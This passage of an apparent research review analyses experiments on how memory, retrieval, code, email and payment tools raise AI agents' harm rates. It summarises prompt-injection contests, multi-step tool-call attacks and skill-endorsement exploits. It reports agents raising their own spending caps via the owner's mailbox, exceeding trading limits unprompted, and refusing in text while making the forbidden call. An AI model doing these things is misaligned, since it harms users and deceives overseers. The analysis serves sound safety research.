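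Checking an agent's stored notes one by one may miss harm that arises from their combination. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes work on an attack called EvoBreak, in which individually harmless experiences become harmful when the agent recalls them together. This harm is conjunctive even though it arises within a single grant, memory.

### Longer context and other mixtures

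Memory also lengthens the text a model reads, which could weaken its judgement whatever the text is about. Results with the matched neutral notes largely rule this out for the tool settings. Liang and colleagues also have indirect evidence against it, because their notes shifted judgement in opposite directions, which length alone would not do. Notes from users who had asked for kindness made models more lenient towards those users' later work, whereas notes from users who had asked for rigour made them harsher. With the rigour notes, Opus 4.7 invented flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1% with no memory.

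The other experiment by Al-Tawaha and colleagues leaves the question open. They gave agents on OpenClaw and a similar platform, SecLaw, a saved workflow that would expose passwords if the agent repeated it. They kept the workflow the same and added up to 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of unrelated developer conversations to the memory. A program searched the output for known passwords, so no judge was needed. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4, and exposure rose with the amount of added text in all seven combinations of model and platform. With GPT-5.4, it reached two of the 20 test tasks (10%) on OpenClaw and six (30%) on SecLaw.

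Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest two causes. The added text may distract the model from its safety instructions, or the discussion of configurations and services may make handling passwords seem routine. Each added conversation increases both the amount of text and the discussion of these topics, so the experiment cannot separate the two causes. Filler of the same length on an unrelated topic, such as gardening, would help separate them.

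Freezing the memory or choosing the page in advance also removes decisions that a deployed model would make. A live assistant might correct a bad note or build on it. With retrieval, it first has to decide whether to look anything up. When Nawal and colleagues left that choice to the model, Qwen2.5-3B fetched a page for 85% of harmful requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 27% and o4-mini for 1.4%. The study's scores measure the effect of reading a page, but the effect of granting retrieval also depends on how often the model uses it, so it would be very small for o4-mini.

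## Experiments that add code execution, email or payment

Code execution, email and payment access let a model act, whereas retrieval and memory change what it reads. Granting a model one of these action tools can raise the harm rate by making some harms possible, since a model with no payment tool cannot move money. It may also change the model's disposition, so that the model does something it would have refused to do in conversation. A cap on payments limits the harm the tool makes possible but does not undo any change in disposition. Few experiments separate the two effects.

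### A bank with a $1,000 limit

The most direct payment experiment is *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, by Yu, Carroll and Bentley. They asked two open models to transfer money in a simulated bank. The bank's rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting larger sums to avoid the cap.

Each request ran under three conditions: with no tools, so the model could only reply in text; with a transfer tool in a bank that recorded forbidden transfers but let them through; and with the same tool in a bank that blocked them. There were 50 requests for each of five types of pressure, for a total of 1,500 runs across two models and three conditions. None of the requests came from an attacker. The table shows how often the models attempted or completed a forbidden transfer when they had the tool.

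| Type of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with little added pressure | 63% | 0% |
| Ambiguity: the request calls the transfer an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Complexity: the model must do arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Authority: the request claims an administrator's override | 44% | 26% |
| Utility: the request describes an emergency | 12% | 18% |

With the same tool and the same limit, models broke the rules at rates from 0% to 85%, depending on the model and the wording. Llama broke them far less often in emergencies than at baseline, so pressure did not always increase rule-breaking.

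Yu and colleagues contrast these rates with 0% in the text-only condition and conclude that access to tools causes the violations. That 0% is true by definition, so it is fairer to compare the rates with how often the models broke the rules in text, for instance by recommending a forbidden transfer. The abstract reports perfect compliance in text for both models, but the results section gives Mistral violation rates of 2% under authority and 18% under both complexity and utility. In emergencies, Mistral broke the rules in 18% of runs with or without the tool.

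Llama never broke the rules in text, so its behaviour did change when it had the tool. The experiment cannot show whether the change came from seeing the tool, being asked to use it or being able to complete the transfer. Both models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

One example raises a further doubt. When asked to move $2,000 as an "internal correction", the model refused in text, made two transfers of $1,000 in the permissive bank, and tried a single transfer of $2,000 in the blocking one. Its first transfer should have been the same in both banks, because it had the same information until then and the researchers had turned off random variation in its output. Either something else differed between the conditions or the output was less repeatable than they intended.

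### Attempted and completed violations

On requests that needed arithmetic, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of runs and completed one in 41%. Yu and colleagues take the gap as evidence that counting only completed harm leaves out about half the problem.

The gap probably comes from the design instead. The 41% completion rate cannot refer to the 50 runs in the permissive bank alone, because 41% of 50 is 20.5 runs. The paper gives a sample of 100, which appears to combine those runs with the 50 in the blocking bank, so the completion rate could not exceed 50%. If the model attempted a forbidden transfer in 41 runs in each bank, and only the permissive bank let them through, the attempt rate would be 82% and the completion rate 41%. On this reading, the model attempted forbidden transfers equally often in both banks, and the completion rate is half the attempt rate because half the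 runs had a block.

Recording both the attempt rate and the completed harm rate is useful. If a firm's payment filter stops every forbidden transfer, the completed harm rate is zero, but the attempt rate estimates how often such transfers would go through if the filter failed.

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) separates these stages in tests of much newer models. People in a public contest wrote 4,371 attacks on a simulated payment agent, and Uchibeke replayed them against 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Some runs added a check that compared each payment with the agent's permissions before it could go through. The table covers the three contest levels at which the agent was allowed to pay only some recipients.

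| Outcome of a run | No check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| The model requested a payment | 28,543 of 76,842 (37%) | 25,527 of 69,297 (37%) |
| A payment went through | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| A forbidden recipient got money | 140 (0.18%) | 0 |

A tester could report either a 37% rate or a 0.18% rate for the unchecked runs, a difference of about 200 times. Most of the 37% isn't harm, because nearly all the requests came from one level, where the agent's instructions told it to pay an approved recipient when a transfer had the right paperwork.

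The check denied 148 calls because of the recipient, but it did not make the models less inclined to attempt forbidden payments. Its perfect record is weak evidence of its quality because the check and the scoring use the same list of approved recipients, so any check that works as designed will score zero. Uchibeke's company also develops the check. Two contest sessions produced half of the 140 failures, so there were fewer than 140 independent events. In the attack that caused most of the damage at one level, the contestant pasted in a fake message saying that the bank had already verified the recipient.

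AI agents can make harmful payments and trades even when no attacker is involved. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, on decisions about trading, lending, prices and wages. Between 8.5% and 40.6% of the models' actions broke a rule. In one set of cases, an agent managing investments had a limit on how much of an asset it could hold. No model exceeded the limit when a user asked it to, but two models exceeded it in 92% and 94% of their trades when nobody asked them to and they had a return target to meet. Testing only whether the models refuse improper requests would have missed these violations.

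In both newer tests, the model had its financial tools in every run, so the tests measure how models behave with such access rather than how much risk the access adds.

### Does a tool make a model more willing?

A tester can isolate a model's disposition by showing it a tool but telling it to answer in words. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, 2026) point out that the fund-transfer experiment lacks this condition. They included it in their own tests of eight open models on a standard set of harmful requests. The averages below give each model equal weight.

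| Condition | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 92% |
| Instructions written for an agent, but no tools | 94% |
| Tools visible, with an instruction to answer in words | 77% |
| Tools visible, with an instruction to use them | 53% |

Agent-style instructions alone made little difference. Compared with ordinary conversation, refusal rates fell by about 16 percentage points when the models could see the tools and by 39 points when they also had to use them. For Llama 3.1 70B, the version used in the fund-transfer experiment, the rate fell from 89% in conversation to 72% with the tools visible and 61% with the instruction to use them. Much of the drop in that model's refusals may therefore occur before it tries to act.

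The exact effect sizes are uncertain because a second model judged written replies in the two conditions without tools, while a program looked for harmful tool calls in the others. If the result holds, disabling a payment tool but leaving it visible to the model would prevent payments without fully restoring the model's caution.

A model's refusals in chat can be a very poor guide to what it does with tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha et al., 2026) compared five open models on matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, both in chat and with tools for actions such as wire transfers. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. The highest figure was for Qwen3-14B, which made unsafe calls on 54% of all the harmful requests, so it was hardly any safer on those it had refused in chat. Only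 the tool versions of the requests named specific tools, so the wording may explain some of the difference.

Command R 7B had the lowest figure partly because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests. Every one of those calls was unsafe. An agent that used tools more often might do more harm even if a smaller share of its calls were unsafe.

Models can also refuse a request in their written reply while carrying it out with a tool. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports that when instructions encouraged GPT-5.2 to use tools, 211 of its 266 written refusals came with the forbidden tool call. A tester who read only the replies would have counted all 266 as safe. Under the same instructions, 7% of Claude's written refusals came with the forbidden call.

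The effect varies widely between tests. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) covers models that process images as well as text, and found that tools raised the rate of failed refusals by 5.7 points on average. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 13.6% to 18.1%. These results come from different tools and requests, so they do not show that stronger models are less affected.

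### Code execution

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents*, found that models completing a coding task can produce harmful text that they refuse to write when asked directly. That comparison changes the purpose of the request as well as the tools, so it cannot isolate the effect of code execution.

In a closer comparison, the researchers gave four models from late 2025 the same task files, either in a single chat prompt or in a workspace where the models could run code. Across three tasks, the models produced seriously harmful text in an average of 92% of cases in chat and 83% with code execution. The rate fell by 17 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 22 for Grok 4.1 but rose by 4 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2 for GPT-5.2. A model can write harmful text without running code, so these differences reflect what the models were willing or able to finish,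 rather than new harms that code execution made possible. The results do not show that running code always makes a model more compliant. The researchers built the tasks to provoke failures, so the rates don't measure how often models produce harmful text in ordinary programming.

An agent must be able to act to damage files and systems, and it can do so during ordinary work. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 150 harmless-looking tasks and checked for both success and unwanted damage. In one task, the user wants a script that adds one file to another and can run repeatedly without duplicating material. The agent achieves this by emptying the second file, which the user never asked it to change.

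Four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95% of the tasks on average. They completed 58% while also causing the harm that the test was designed to detect. The researchers selected the 150 tasks that best fitted their criteria from a pool of 1,046 that had already led weaker models to do harm, so the 58% is not an estimate of how often coding agents damage files.

An agent can have a low harm rate because it cannot do the tasks. To rule this out, *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 212 risky coding tasks with a harmless version and scored an agent only on tasks whose harmless version it completed every time. The risky versions contained a dangerous request from the user or misleading material in the files. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, did harm on 20.9% of the risky tasks it was scored on.

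That figure is the share of tasks in which at least one of four runs caused harm. The average rate for a single run could therefore be from 5.2%, if each of those tasks went wrong in one run, to 20.9%, if each went wrong in all four.

The harness made a large difference for some models. GLM-5.3 did harm on 28% of tasks in Mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness, and on 77% in OpenAI's Codex, although it completed the same share of harmless tasks in both. Feng and colleagues think Codex's instructions to keep going until the problem is solved may be partly responsible. In one Codex run, Kimi K3 recognised that a change would expose customers' data and considered stopping, but went ahead because Codex's instructions were to work without asking for approval. Since all these agents could run code, the difference in harm comes from other parts of the system.

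None of these coding benchmarks removes the ability to run commands while leaving the agent otherwise unchanged, but such an experiment is feasible. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) compares how well the same Claude Code and Codex programs work with their usual tools, with a command shell but no file-editing tools, and with a single code-execution tool. A tester could add checks for harm to this kind of comparison.

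*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* reports a small test that narrowed an agent's tools and looked for unsafe behaviour. With the full list, the agent used a more powerful tool than the job needed in 40% of runs. With a shorter list it never did, but task success fell by 10%. A tester should also check that the agent uses the tool under study. Jarmak describes a task that ran for 41 turns in which the agent never called the tool being tested, so the runs with and without that tool were effectively the same.

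### Email

The largest email experiment, *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), was a contest in which 839 participants attacked a simulated assistant that could read a mailbox and send mail. An attacker wrote one email, which the assistant might read when its user asked for a summary or had a question. The attack succeeded if the assistant sent a specified message to a specified address and no active defence detected the attack. At the hardest level, the message had to contain a profit forecast from another email.

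The researchers recorded how far each attack got, even when a defence had detected it. The first phase drew about 371,000 attempts, of which about 362,000 reached the model.

| Stage reached | Attack not detected | Attack detected |
|---|---|---|
| The model read the email | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| It tried to send a message | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| The address was correct | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| The content was correct too | 3,000 | 21,400 |

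Fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded, but the model made exactly the call the attacker wanted about 24,400 times, or for nearly 7% of the emails it read. The defences caught seven-eighths of these calls. As with the blocked bank transfers, the success rate measures the model and its safeguards together.

The success rate per attempt also understates what a persistent attacker can do. At the hardest level, 60% of the teams that attacked GPT-4o-mini behind a text filter eventually succeeded, compared with 17% when all the defences were active.

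The contest used GPT-4o-mini and Phi-3, both from 2024. Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed the attacks on other models, and the attacks worked 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 23% on GPT-5. They also had a model write 500 new attacks using techniques from the contest. These succeeded 18% of the time on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2. The lower rates suggest progress, but the contestants had adapted their attacks after seeing them fail, and nobody did this with the new ones.

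The risk of giving an agent email access also depends on who can write to its inbox. In the email tests from *ClawSafety* (2026), the agent rejected every request from an unknown address, and requests to send out data worked best when they appeared to come from a team lead or direct manager. Limiting an assistant to trusted senders would therefore not stop an attacker who had taken over a manager's account.

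All the contest's assistants could both read and send email. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies these two permissions separately, even though many email systems let an administrator grant one without the other. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) comes closest. It describes a test that labelled tools as "read", "write" or "administer" but still let the agents use all of them. The labels alone often delayed the use of an overly powerful tool but didn't prevent it, especially after another tool had failed.

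A test that grants rights separately would need to measure more than stolen data, because an assistant that cannot send email will leak nothing by email, however willing it is to do so. The tester could give some assistants a sending tool that looks real and records each call but delivers nothing. The number of attempted sends would measure how readily an assistant obeys a hostile email. Comparing these assistants with others that have no sending tool, and can comply only in their written replies, would show whether having the tool makes an assistant more willing to obey. The same design would work for payments.

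### Why these rates cannot rank the three

It is tempting to line up the results and conclude that one of the three capabilities is the most dangerous.

| Capability | Source | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Yu and colleagues | An attempted or completed forbidden transfer | 0% to 85% |
| Payment | Uchibeke | Money reaches a forbidden recipient, with no check | 0.18% |
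| Code execution | Feng and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 does harm in any of four runs | 21% to 29% |
| Code execution | *VeriHarm-Bench* | Claude Opus 4.8 completes the task but also does harm | 72% |
| Email | Abdelnabi and colleagues | An undetected attack sends the right message | Under 1% |
| Email | Abdelnabi and colleagues | A replayed attack works on GPT-5 | 23% |

Payment could rank first or last, depending on which row a reader picks. The tests count different events and select for failure to different degrees. For example, Uchibeke replayed every usable attack from a contest, including hopeless ones, whereas *VeriHarm-Bench* contains only tasks that had already led at least one model to cause harm. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) similarly distinguishes between a hijacked agent calling an unauthorised tool and one sending protected data to an outsider.

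Two benchmarks for the same capability can give opposite results about which model is safer. In *V³AST-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 did harm on 21% to 29% of tasks, depending on the harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 57% to 64%. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Opus did harm on 72% of tasks and Sol on 51%. The choice of benchmark could therefore also change which of two capabilities appears more harmful.

Abdelnabi and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison of tools when they adapted their email attacks to other actions and tested them all on GPT-4o. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time at sending an email, 45% at deleting a calendar entry and 28% at uploading a file. But a model rewrote the attacks for the last two actions, so the lower rates could reflect weaker attacks rather than safer tools.

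A fair ranking would also have to account for how often the assistant uses each capability and how much harm each failure does. As an invented example, suppose the office assistant reads 500 outside emails a month and makes 20 payments. If it mishandles 1% of the emails and 10% of the payments, email causes five failures a month and payment causes two, even though payment has ten times the failure rate.

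## Experiments that combine capabilities

Even with a fair ranking of single capabilities, the firm would not know what happens when its assistant has two of them. To find out, it needs the harm rates with neither capability, with each one alone, and with both. Very few published experiments report all four. The experiment closest to this design combines skills, the installable bundles of instructions and scripts described earlier, instead of permissions.

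### One skill finds, another acts

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, built a benchmark called SCR-Bench around paths. A path is a sequence in which an agent uses one skill and carries its output into the next. They write the risk of a path $\pi$ as

$$r_\pi = a_\pi \, q_\pi$$

where $a_\pi$ is the chance that the agent follows the path in a given task and $q_\pi$ is the chance that the path, once followed, ends in harm. If an assistant follows some path in 20% of tasks and a tenth of those end badly, the path's risk is 2%. This product is simply how conditional probabilities work, so it is no evidence for the multiplicative rule.

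The part of SCR-Bench that tests "capability flow" has 150 cases. Each pairs a read-only skill that finds something with a skill that can change it, for instance by altering access rights, network settings or scheduled jobs. Nine models tried each case five times in a simulated environment with neither skill, only the discovery skill, only the skill that makes changes, and both. No model caused the harm being tested in the first two conditions. The table shows the rates of harm in the other two and the interaction contrast, which here equals the difference between those rates because the first two are zero.

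| Model | Action skill alone | Both skills | Interaction contrast (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5% | 91.5% | 90.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.7% | 75.5% | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.6% | 48.1% | 46.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.3% | 30.0% | 28.7 |
| GLM-5 | 0.7% | 26.4% | 25.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.3% | 25.5% | 24.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 4.4% | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 1.3% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2% | 0.0% | −1.2 |
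| Average | 1.4% | 33.6% | 32.3 |

On average, the two skills together result in far more harm than the sum of their separate effects. The multiplicative prediction is undefined because the rate with neither skill is zero.

The gap between the combined rate and the sum of the single-skill rates is partly due to the scoring. A run counts as harmful only if the agent finds a target with one skill and then uses the other on that same target, so an agent that lacks either skill should score zero. The 1.4% rate for the action skill alone is therefore a little puzzling, and suggests that some models found the target another way or that the scoring was looser in that condition. The low single-skill rates don't establish that either skill is safe alone, because an agent that changed the wrong access rights would have done harm that the benchmark doesn't count.

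The rates with both skills are more informative because the scoring does not fix them in advance. They range from 0% to 91.5% across models on the same 150 pairs, so how often this harm occurred depended on the model's disposition. For Claude Opus 4.6, the negative contrast amounts to about three runs out of 750.

Xie and colleagues also ran a version that told the agent to use both skills to find a target and act on it. The average rose only to 35.9%, so the models mostly needed no prompting to connect the two. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception, rising from 30.0% to 41.9%.

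### When one skill vouches for another

A skill can also contribute to harm by making a later action look legitimate. In SCR-Bench's test of "trust transfer", an agent decides whether to install a harmful skill, either with no endorsement (the control condition) or after a security-review skill has produced a favourable report. Each of five models made 401 decisions per condition.

In the control condition, Gemini 3.1 Pro installed the harmful skill 22 times (5.5%), and the other four models never did. After the endorsement, Claude Opus 4.6 installed it in 25.2% of trials, and the other four models did so in at least 96.5%. Claude Opus 4.5, the safest model in the capability-flow test, installed it every time and tied for the least safe in this test.

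These two conditions show how much an endorsement adds when an agent can already install skills, which is 83 points on average. They don't show whether harms add or multiply, because testing that takes four conditions. One of the missing conditions, an endorsement for an agent that cannot install anything, would have a rate of zero by construction. Ratios are hardly usable either. Gemini's rate rose nearly 18-fold, but the other models' ratios are undefined because their rates started at zero. The ratio of the two averages is about 76, but its denominator comes entirely from Gemini's 22 failures.

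The third test concerns "authorisation confusion", in which an agent mistakes advice or background information for permission. Ten models decided whether to approve risky requests in 118 cases involving matters such as finance, privacy or staff. The average approval rate was 15.7% with unrelated background text and 27.0% with related text. The related-text condition specifies no path from one skill to another, so it is closer to the earlier experiments with on-topic documents, although Xie and colleagues present the rise as a result about composed skills. The approval rate was 34.0% in the condition that does include such a path, in which an advisory skill gives a strong assessment but no formal approval.

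On 52 of the cases, Xie and colleagues also tested an advisory skill that reported only plain findings. The approval rate was 18.4%, compared with 14.6% for unrelated text, 35.1% for related text and 39.6% for the stronger advice. Adding a second skill had little effect by itself, and the content of its output mattered much more, which makes the role of composition less clear.

Which model looks most affected can also depend on whether the change is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. Related text raised GPT-5.5's approval rate from 2.9% to 10.2%, which is a factor of 3.5 and an increase of 7 percentage points. It raised Kimi-K2's from 47.3% to 81.9%, a factor of 1.7 and an increase of 35 points. Kimi-K2 could not have matched GPT-5.5's ratio, because its approval rate would have had to exceed 100%.

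| Test | Average change | As a ratio | Bearing on the two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability flow | Contrast of 32 points | Undefined | More than additive, partly because of the scoring |
| Trust transfer | 1.1% to 83.9%, or 83 points | 18 for Gemini, otherwise undefined | Cannot test either |
| Authorisation confusion, related text | 15.7% to 27.0%, or 11 points | 1.7 | Cannot test either |
| Authorisation confusion, strong advice | 15.7% to 34.0%, or 18 points | 2.2 | Cannot test either |

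### More skills, more paths

An agent with many skills has many possible paths. To estimate their combined risk, Xie and colleagues take the average risk $\bar r_k$ of all paths that are $k$ skills long. If there are $N_k$ such paths, the chance that at least one of them leads to harm is

$$R_k = 1 - (1 - \bar r_k)^{N_k}$$

In an invented example, every ordered pair of skills forms a path with a 0.1% risk. Five skills give 20 paths and a combined risk of 2.0%, while ten skills give 90 paths and a combined risk of 8.6%. Doubling the number of skills more than quadruples the combined risk, even though the risk of each path stays the same. If each path uses three skills instead of two, ten skills give 720 paths and a combined risk of 51%.

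The formula extends the rule for independent causes to any number of paths, but Xie and colleagues call it a "risk-accounting approximation rather than an independence claim about real failures". With a 0.1% risk on each of 90 paths, the total risk could be anywhere from 0.1%, if the same runs went wrong on every path, to 9%, if no run went wrong on more than one. Failures that share a cause, such as a model's general readiness to obey hostile text, would bring the total down towards 0.1%.

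An agent usually finishes a task by one path. If it follows at most one path per task, the activation probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, and new skills partly divert the agent from old paths. However many paths there are, the combined risk therefore can't exceed the probability of harm when the agent follows the most dangerous one. The formula is a good reason to worry about a long list of skills, but a firm should not use it to forecast a harm rate.

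### Harmless steps in a row

Checks that look at one action at a time can miss the purpose of a longer sequence. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to generate sequences of two to six tool calls in which every call before the last is harmless on its own. A second component ran each sequence in a simulated environment to confirm that it worked. Across 483 cases and eight models, the attacks succeeded 91.2% of the time on average. An automated judge rated under 2% of the attacker's messages as harmful, and the agents rarely refused. The models are old, with GPT-4.1 among the strongest, so these rates probably overstate the danger for current models.

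To measure what the sequence adds, Li and colleagues also made the final request alone, without the earlier steps. The request alone succeeded in 72.8% of 390 cases, compared with 95.1% for the full sequence. The earlier steps added 22 percentage points, a relative increase of about 30%, and most of the attacks did not need them. Retries may explain some of the difference, because the full attack allowed three attempts at the final step. Over all 483 cases, GPT-4.1's failures fell by about half between the first attempt and the third.

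Prepared sequences made a larger relative difference in a test on real file and browser tools, where the attacker could not see the agent's data in advance. The success rate was 35.5% with them and 12.5% without, but the test had only 32 tasks.

In the main *STAC* experiment, the researchers wrote the early steps into the tested agent's history as if it had already taken them. The agent's tools were the same throughout. *STAC* is evidence that an agent's past actions change what it will do next, and that approving calls one by one misses some harms, but it does not measure the effect of granting a permission.

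### Email access that weakens a payment limit

A test publicised in November 2026 used a setup closer to the office assistant. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026), in *I-HITL*, gave agents a mailbox, a web browser and a digital wallet with a daily spending cap. The wallet's provider asks the owner by email to approve any change to the cap, so an agent with access to the owner's mailbox can approve the change itself.

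The researchers asked ten models to pay three invoices that together exceeded the cap, with 20 runs per model. There was no attacker, and the request did not mention the cap. Nine of the ten models raised their own limit at least once. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, paid what the cap allowed and told the user which invoices remained. It never raised its limit in 20 runs, but that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

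In another experiment, the user asked only for a summary of the inbox, which contained emails from an attacker impersonating the user. Five of the ten models raised the cap and paid the attacker. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports the nine-in-ten figure, but that figure comes from an experiment in which nobody tricked the agents.

Adding a hostile email to the invoice task reduced the number of models that raised the cap from nine to seven. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 raised it less often because they recognised the email as a probable attack and referred the matter to the user. An attack can therefore lower, rather than raise, the harm rate of a model that already exceeds its limits unprompted.

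Every run included both the mailbox and the wallet, so there is no measured rate for an agent with only payment access. Without the mailbox, an agent could still ask for a higher cap but should be unable to approve it. Raising the cap is therefore a conjunctive harm, at least where the agent has no other way to reach the approval message. A control without mailbox access would mainly be useful for counting how often models try to raise the cap.

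The result also shows a problem with treating each permission's scope as fixed. Suppose the office assistant can spend up to 200 euros a day from an account that holds 10,000. Without email access, it can lose at most 200 euros a day through bad payments. If email lets it approve an increase to its own cap, it could lose all 10,000 in a day, although its payment permission has not changed. Adding or multiplying harm rates would miss this, because email has raised the severity of a payment failure as well as its probability.

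The invoices in the experiment were worth only about one US cent each, and models might be more careful with larger amounts. The wallet's provider has since warned customers not to give an agent access to the mailbox that receives approvals. For the office assistant, the equivalent precaution is to send payment approvals to a device the agent can't use.

### Taking parts out of a complete agent

Another way to study combinations is to start from a working agent and remove components. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, first tested four GPT models on 50 harmful chemistry requests, both on their own and inside five scientific harnesses. The most revealing condition was an adaptive attack, which rewrites each request in response to the model's previous answers.

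The attack succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-5.5 alone and on 38% to 60% inside the harnesses. Lee and colleagues then removed parts of two of the harnesses, STELLA and Biomni, both built for biomedical research.

| Configuration | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2% | 2% |
| STELLA, complete | 54% | 30% |
| STELLA without external tools | 52% | 28% |
| STELLA without memory | 56% | 34% |
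| Biomni, complete | 56% | 28% |
| Biomni without tools | 60% | 22% |

With GPT-5.5, STELLA adds 52 points. Removing its external tools reduces that increase by 2 points, and removing its memory raises it by 2. Each 2-point difference corresponds to one request, and Lee and colleagues ran the adaptive attack only once per configuration because of its cost. The 54% result has a 95% interval of roughly 40% to 68%. The experiment therefore shows that the whole harness has a large effect but can't distinguish the three versions of STELLA.

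These results do not show that tools and memory are harmless. If either were enough on its own to weaken the model's refusals, removing only one would change nothing, as with the attacker's two interchangeable ways in from the earlier example. Detecting this would require testing a version with neither tools nor memory, which Lee and colleagues do not report.

The cause may also be a component that was not removed. STELLA kept its code interpreter even without external tools, because it uses the interpreter to produce its final answer. The harness's instructions, extra context and repeated calls to the model also remained. Lee and colleagues explain that these parts depend on one another. Removing one can break the workflow, and rewriting the instructions to repair it changes a second component.

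The effect of a harness also depends on the model. The CACTUS harness raised the adaptive attack's success rate by 58 points with GPT-5.5 but lowered it by 20 with GPT-5.2, which was already at 56% without a harness. Because the effect changed direction, it is an interaction on both scales. The harnesses that made models better at science did not consistently make them less safe. With GPT-5.2 and no adaptive attack, DrugAgent cut accuracy on science questions from 62% to 28% and raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded at least once in three tries from 2% to 72%. STELLA raised accuracy to 76% and left the harmful share at 2%.

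Changing the harness sometimes has a smaller effect. In *OpenSkillRisk*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 263 risky skills, one at a time. GLM 5.1 took unsafe actions in 18.6% of cases when run in OpenAI's Codex and 20.9% when run in Claude Code.

### All eight combinations of three defences

Testing every combination is practical and avoids the problem that Lee and colleagues met. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of three defences against prompt injection. Path confinement blocks calls that could carry hostile instructions or private data through to a harmful effect. Effect verification checks whether the user's request authorises what a call would do. Boundary adaptation adjusts how calls are handled at the point of execution, mainly to avoid needless refusals.

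The researchers tested all eight on/off combinations of three defences on AgentDojo, one of the standard sets of prompt-injection tests they used. They ran each combination on the same 1,167 cases with one model, Qwen-3.8-27B, which gave 9,336 scored outcomes.

| Defences switched on | Attack success | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Path confinement | 0% | 13.6% |
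| Effect verification | 0% | 64.6% |
| Boundary adaptation | 33.3% | 76.8% |
| Confinement and verification | 0% | 65.2% |
| Confinement and adaptation | 0% | 13.6% |
| Verification and adaptation | 0% | 66.2% |
| All three | 0% | 67.2% |

Confinement and verification each reduce the attack success rate from 37.4% to 0% on their own, so their benefits overlap completely. Adding the two reductions would give a rate of −37.4% with both in place. Multiplying their effects gives the correct rate of 0%, but so would any rule that cannot produce a negative rate.

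Switching off all three defences raises attack success from 0% to 37.4%. A tester who switched off only one at a time, leaving the other two on, would find that it stayed at 0% and might conclude that none of them mattered. The STELLA results would look much the same if its components overlapped in this way.

Confinement and verification interact differently in their effect on task completion. Confinement alone cuts the completion rate from 76.8% to 13.6%, which makes it look unusable. Once verification is on, adding confinement does not lower the completion rate, because verification can restore authorised calls that confinement would have blocked. Someone who tested confinement only by itself would have wrongly rejected it.

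Defences can also interfere with each other. On another benchmark, PASB, attacks succeeded 41.4% of the time with no defence and 31.0% with confinement. Boundary adaptation alone left the rate at 41.4%, so the two together should give 31.0% whether their effects add or multiply, but the actual rate was 39.7%. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 58 cases, in which case the difference would be only five cases and may be due to chance.

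### The missing experiment on permissions

No published experiment appears to examine retrieval, memory, code execution, email and payment access the way *PACE* examined defences. Several studies come close in one respect.

Rodríguez and colleagues showed models seven general tools, including ones for sending email, transferring funds, running code and searching the web. The models saw all seven together, so the fall in refusals can't be attributed to any one tool. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) includes a factorial analysis, but it varies parts of the user's request. Its agent has one tool, which fetches a web page, and the paper leaves messaging, payment and code execution to future work. Wang and colleagues' control varied the skills in the prompt, not the tools.

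*Lingering Authority* (2026) varies how much a coding agent can access. With full access, the agent broke a rule in every run of the main test. The rate fell to 82% with a fixed list of allowed tools and 86% with a coarse sandbox. With a system that also limited access by resource, effect and stage of the task, there were no violations in 85 runs. In the 17 scenarios tested, this is good evidence that narrow scope can matter more than a shorter list of tools. But each arrangement changes many permissions at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much any one permission contributes to the harm.

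The number of runs is probably not the obstacle. Dividing the 9,336 runs in the defence experiment among the 32 configurations of the office assistant's five grants would give each configuration about 290. The earlier calculation required 50 per configuration for an average 6-point interaction between two grants. Even allowing for repeated use of the same tasks, that leaves a reasonable margin for harms that are fairly common in tests.

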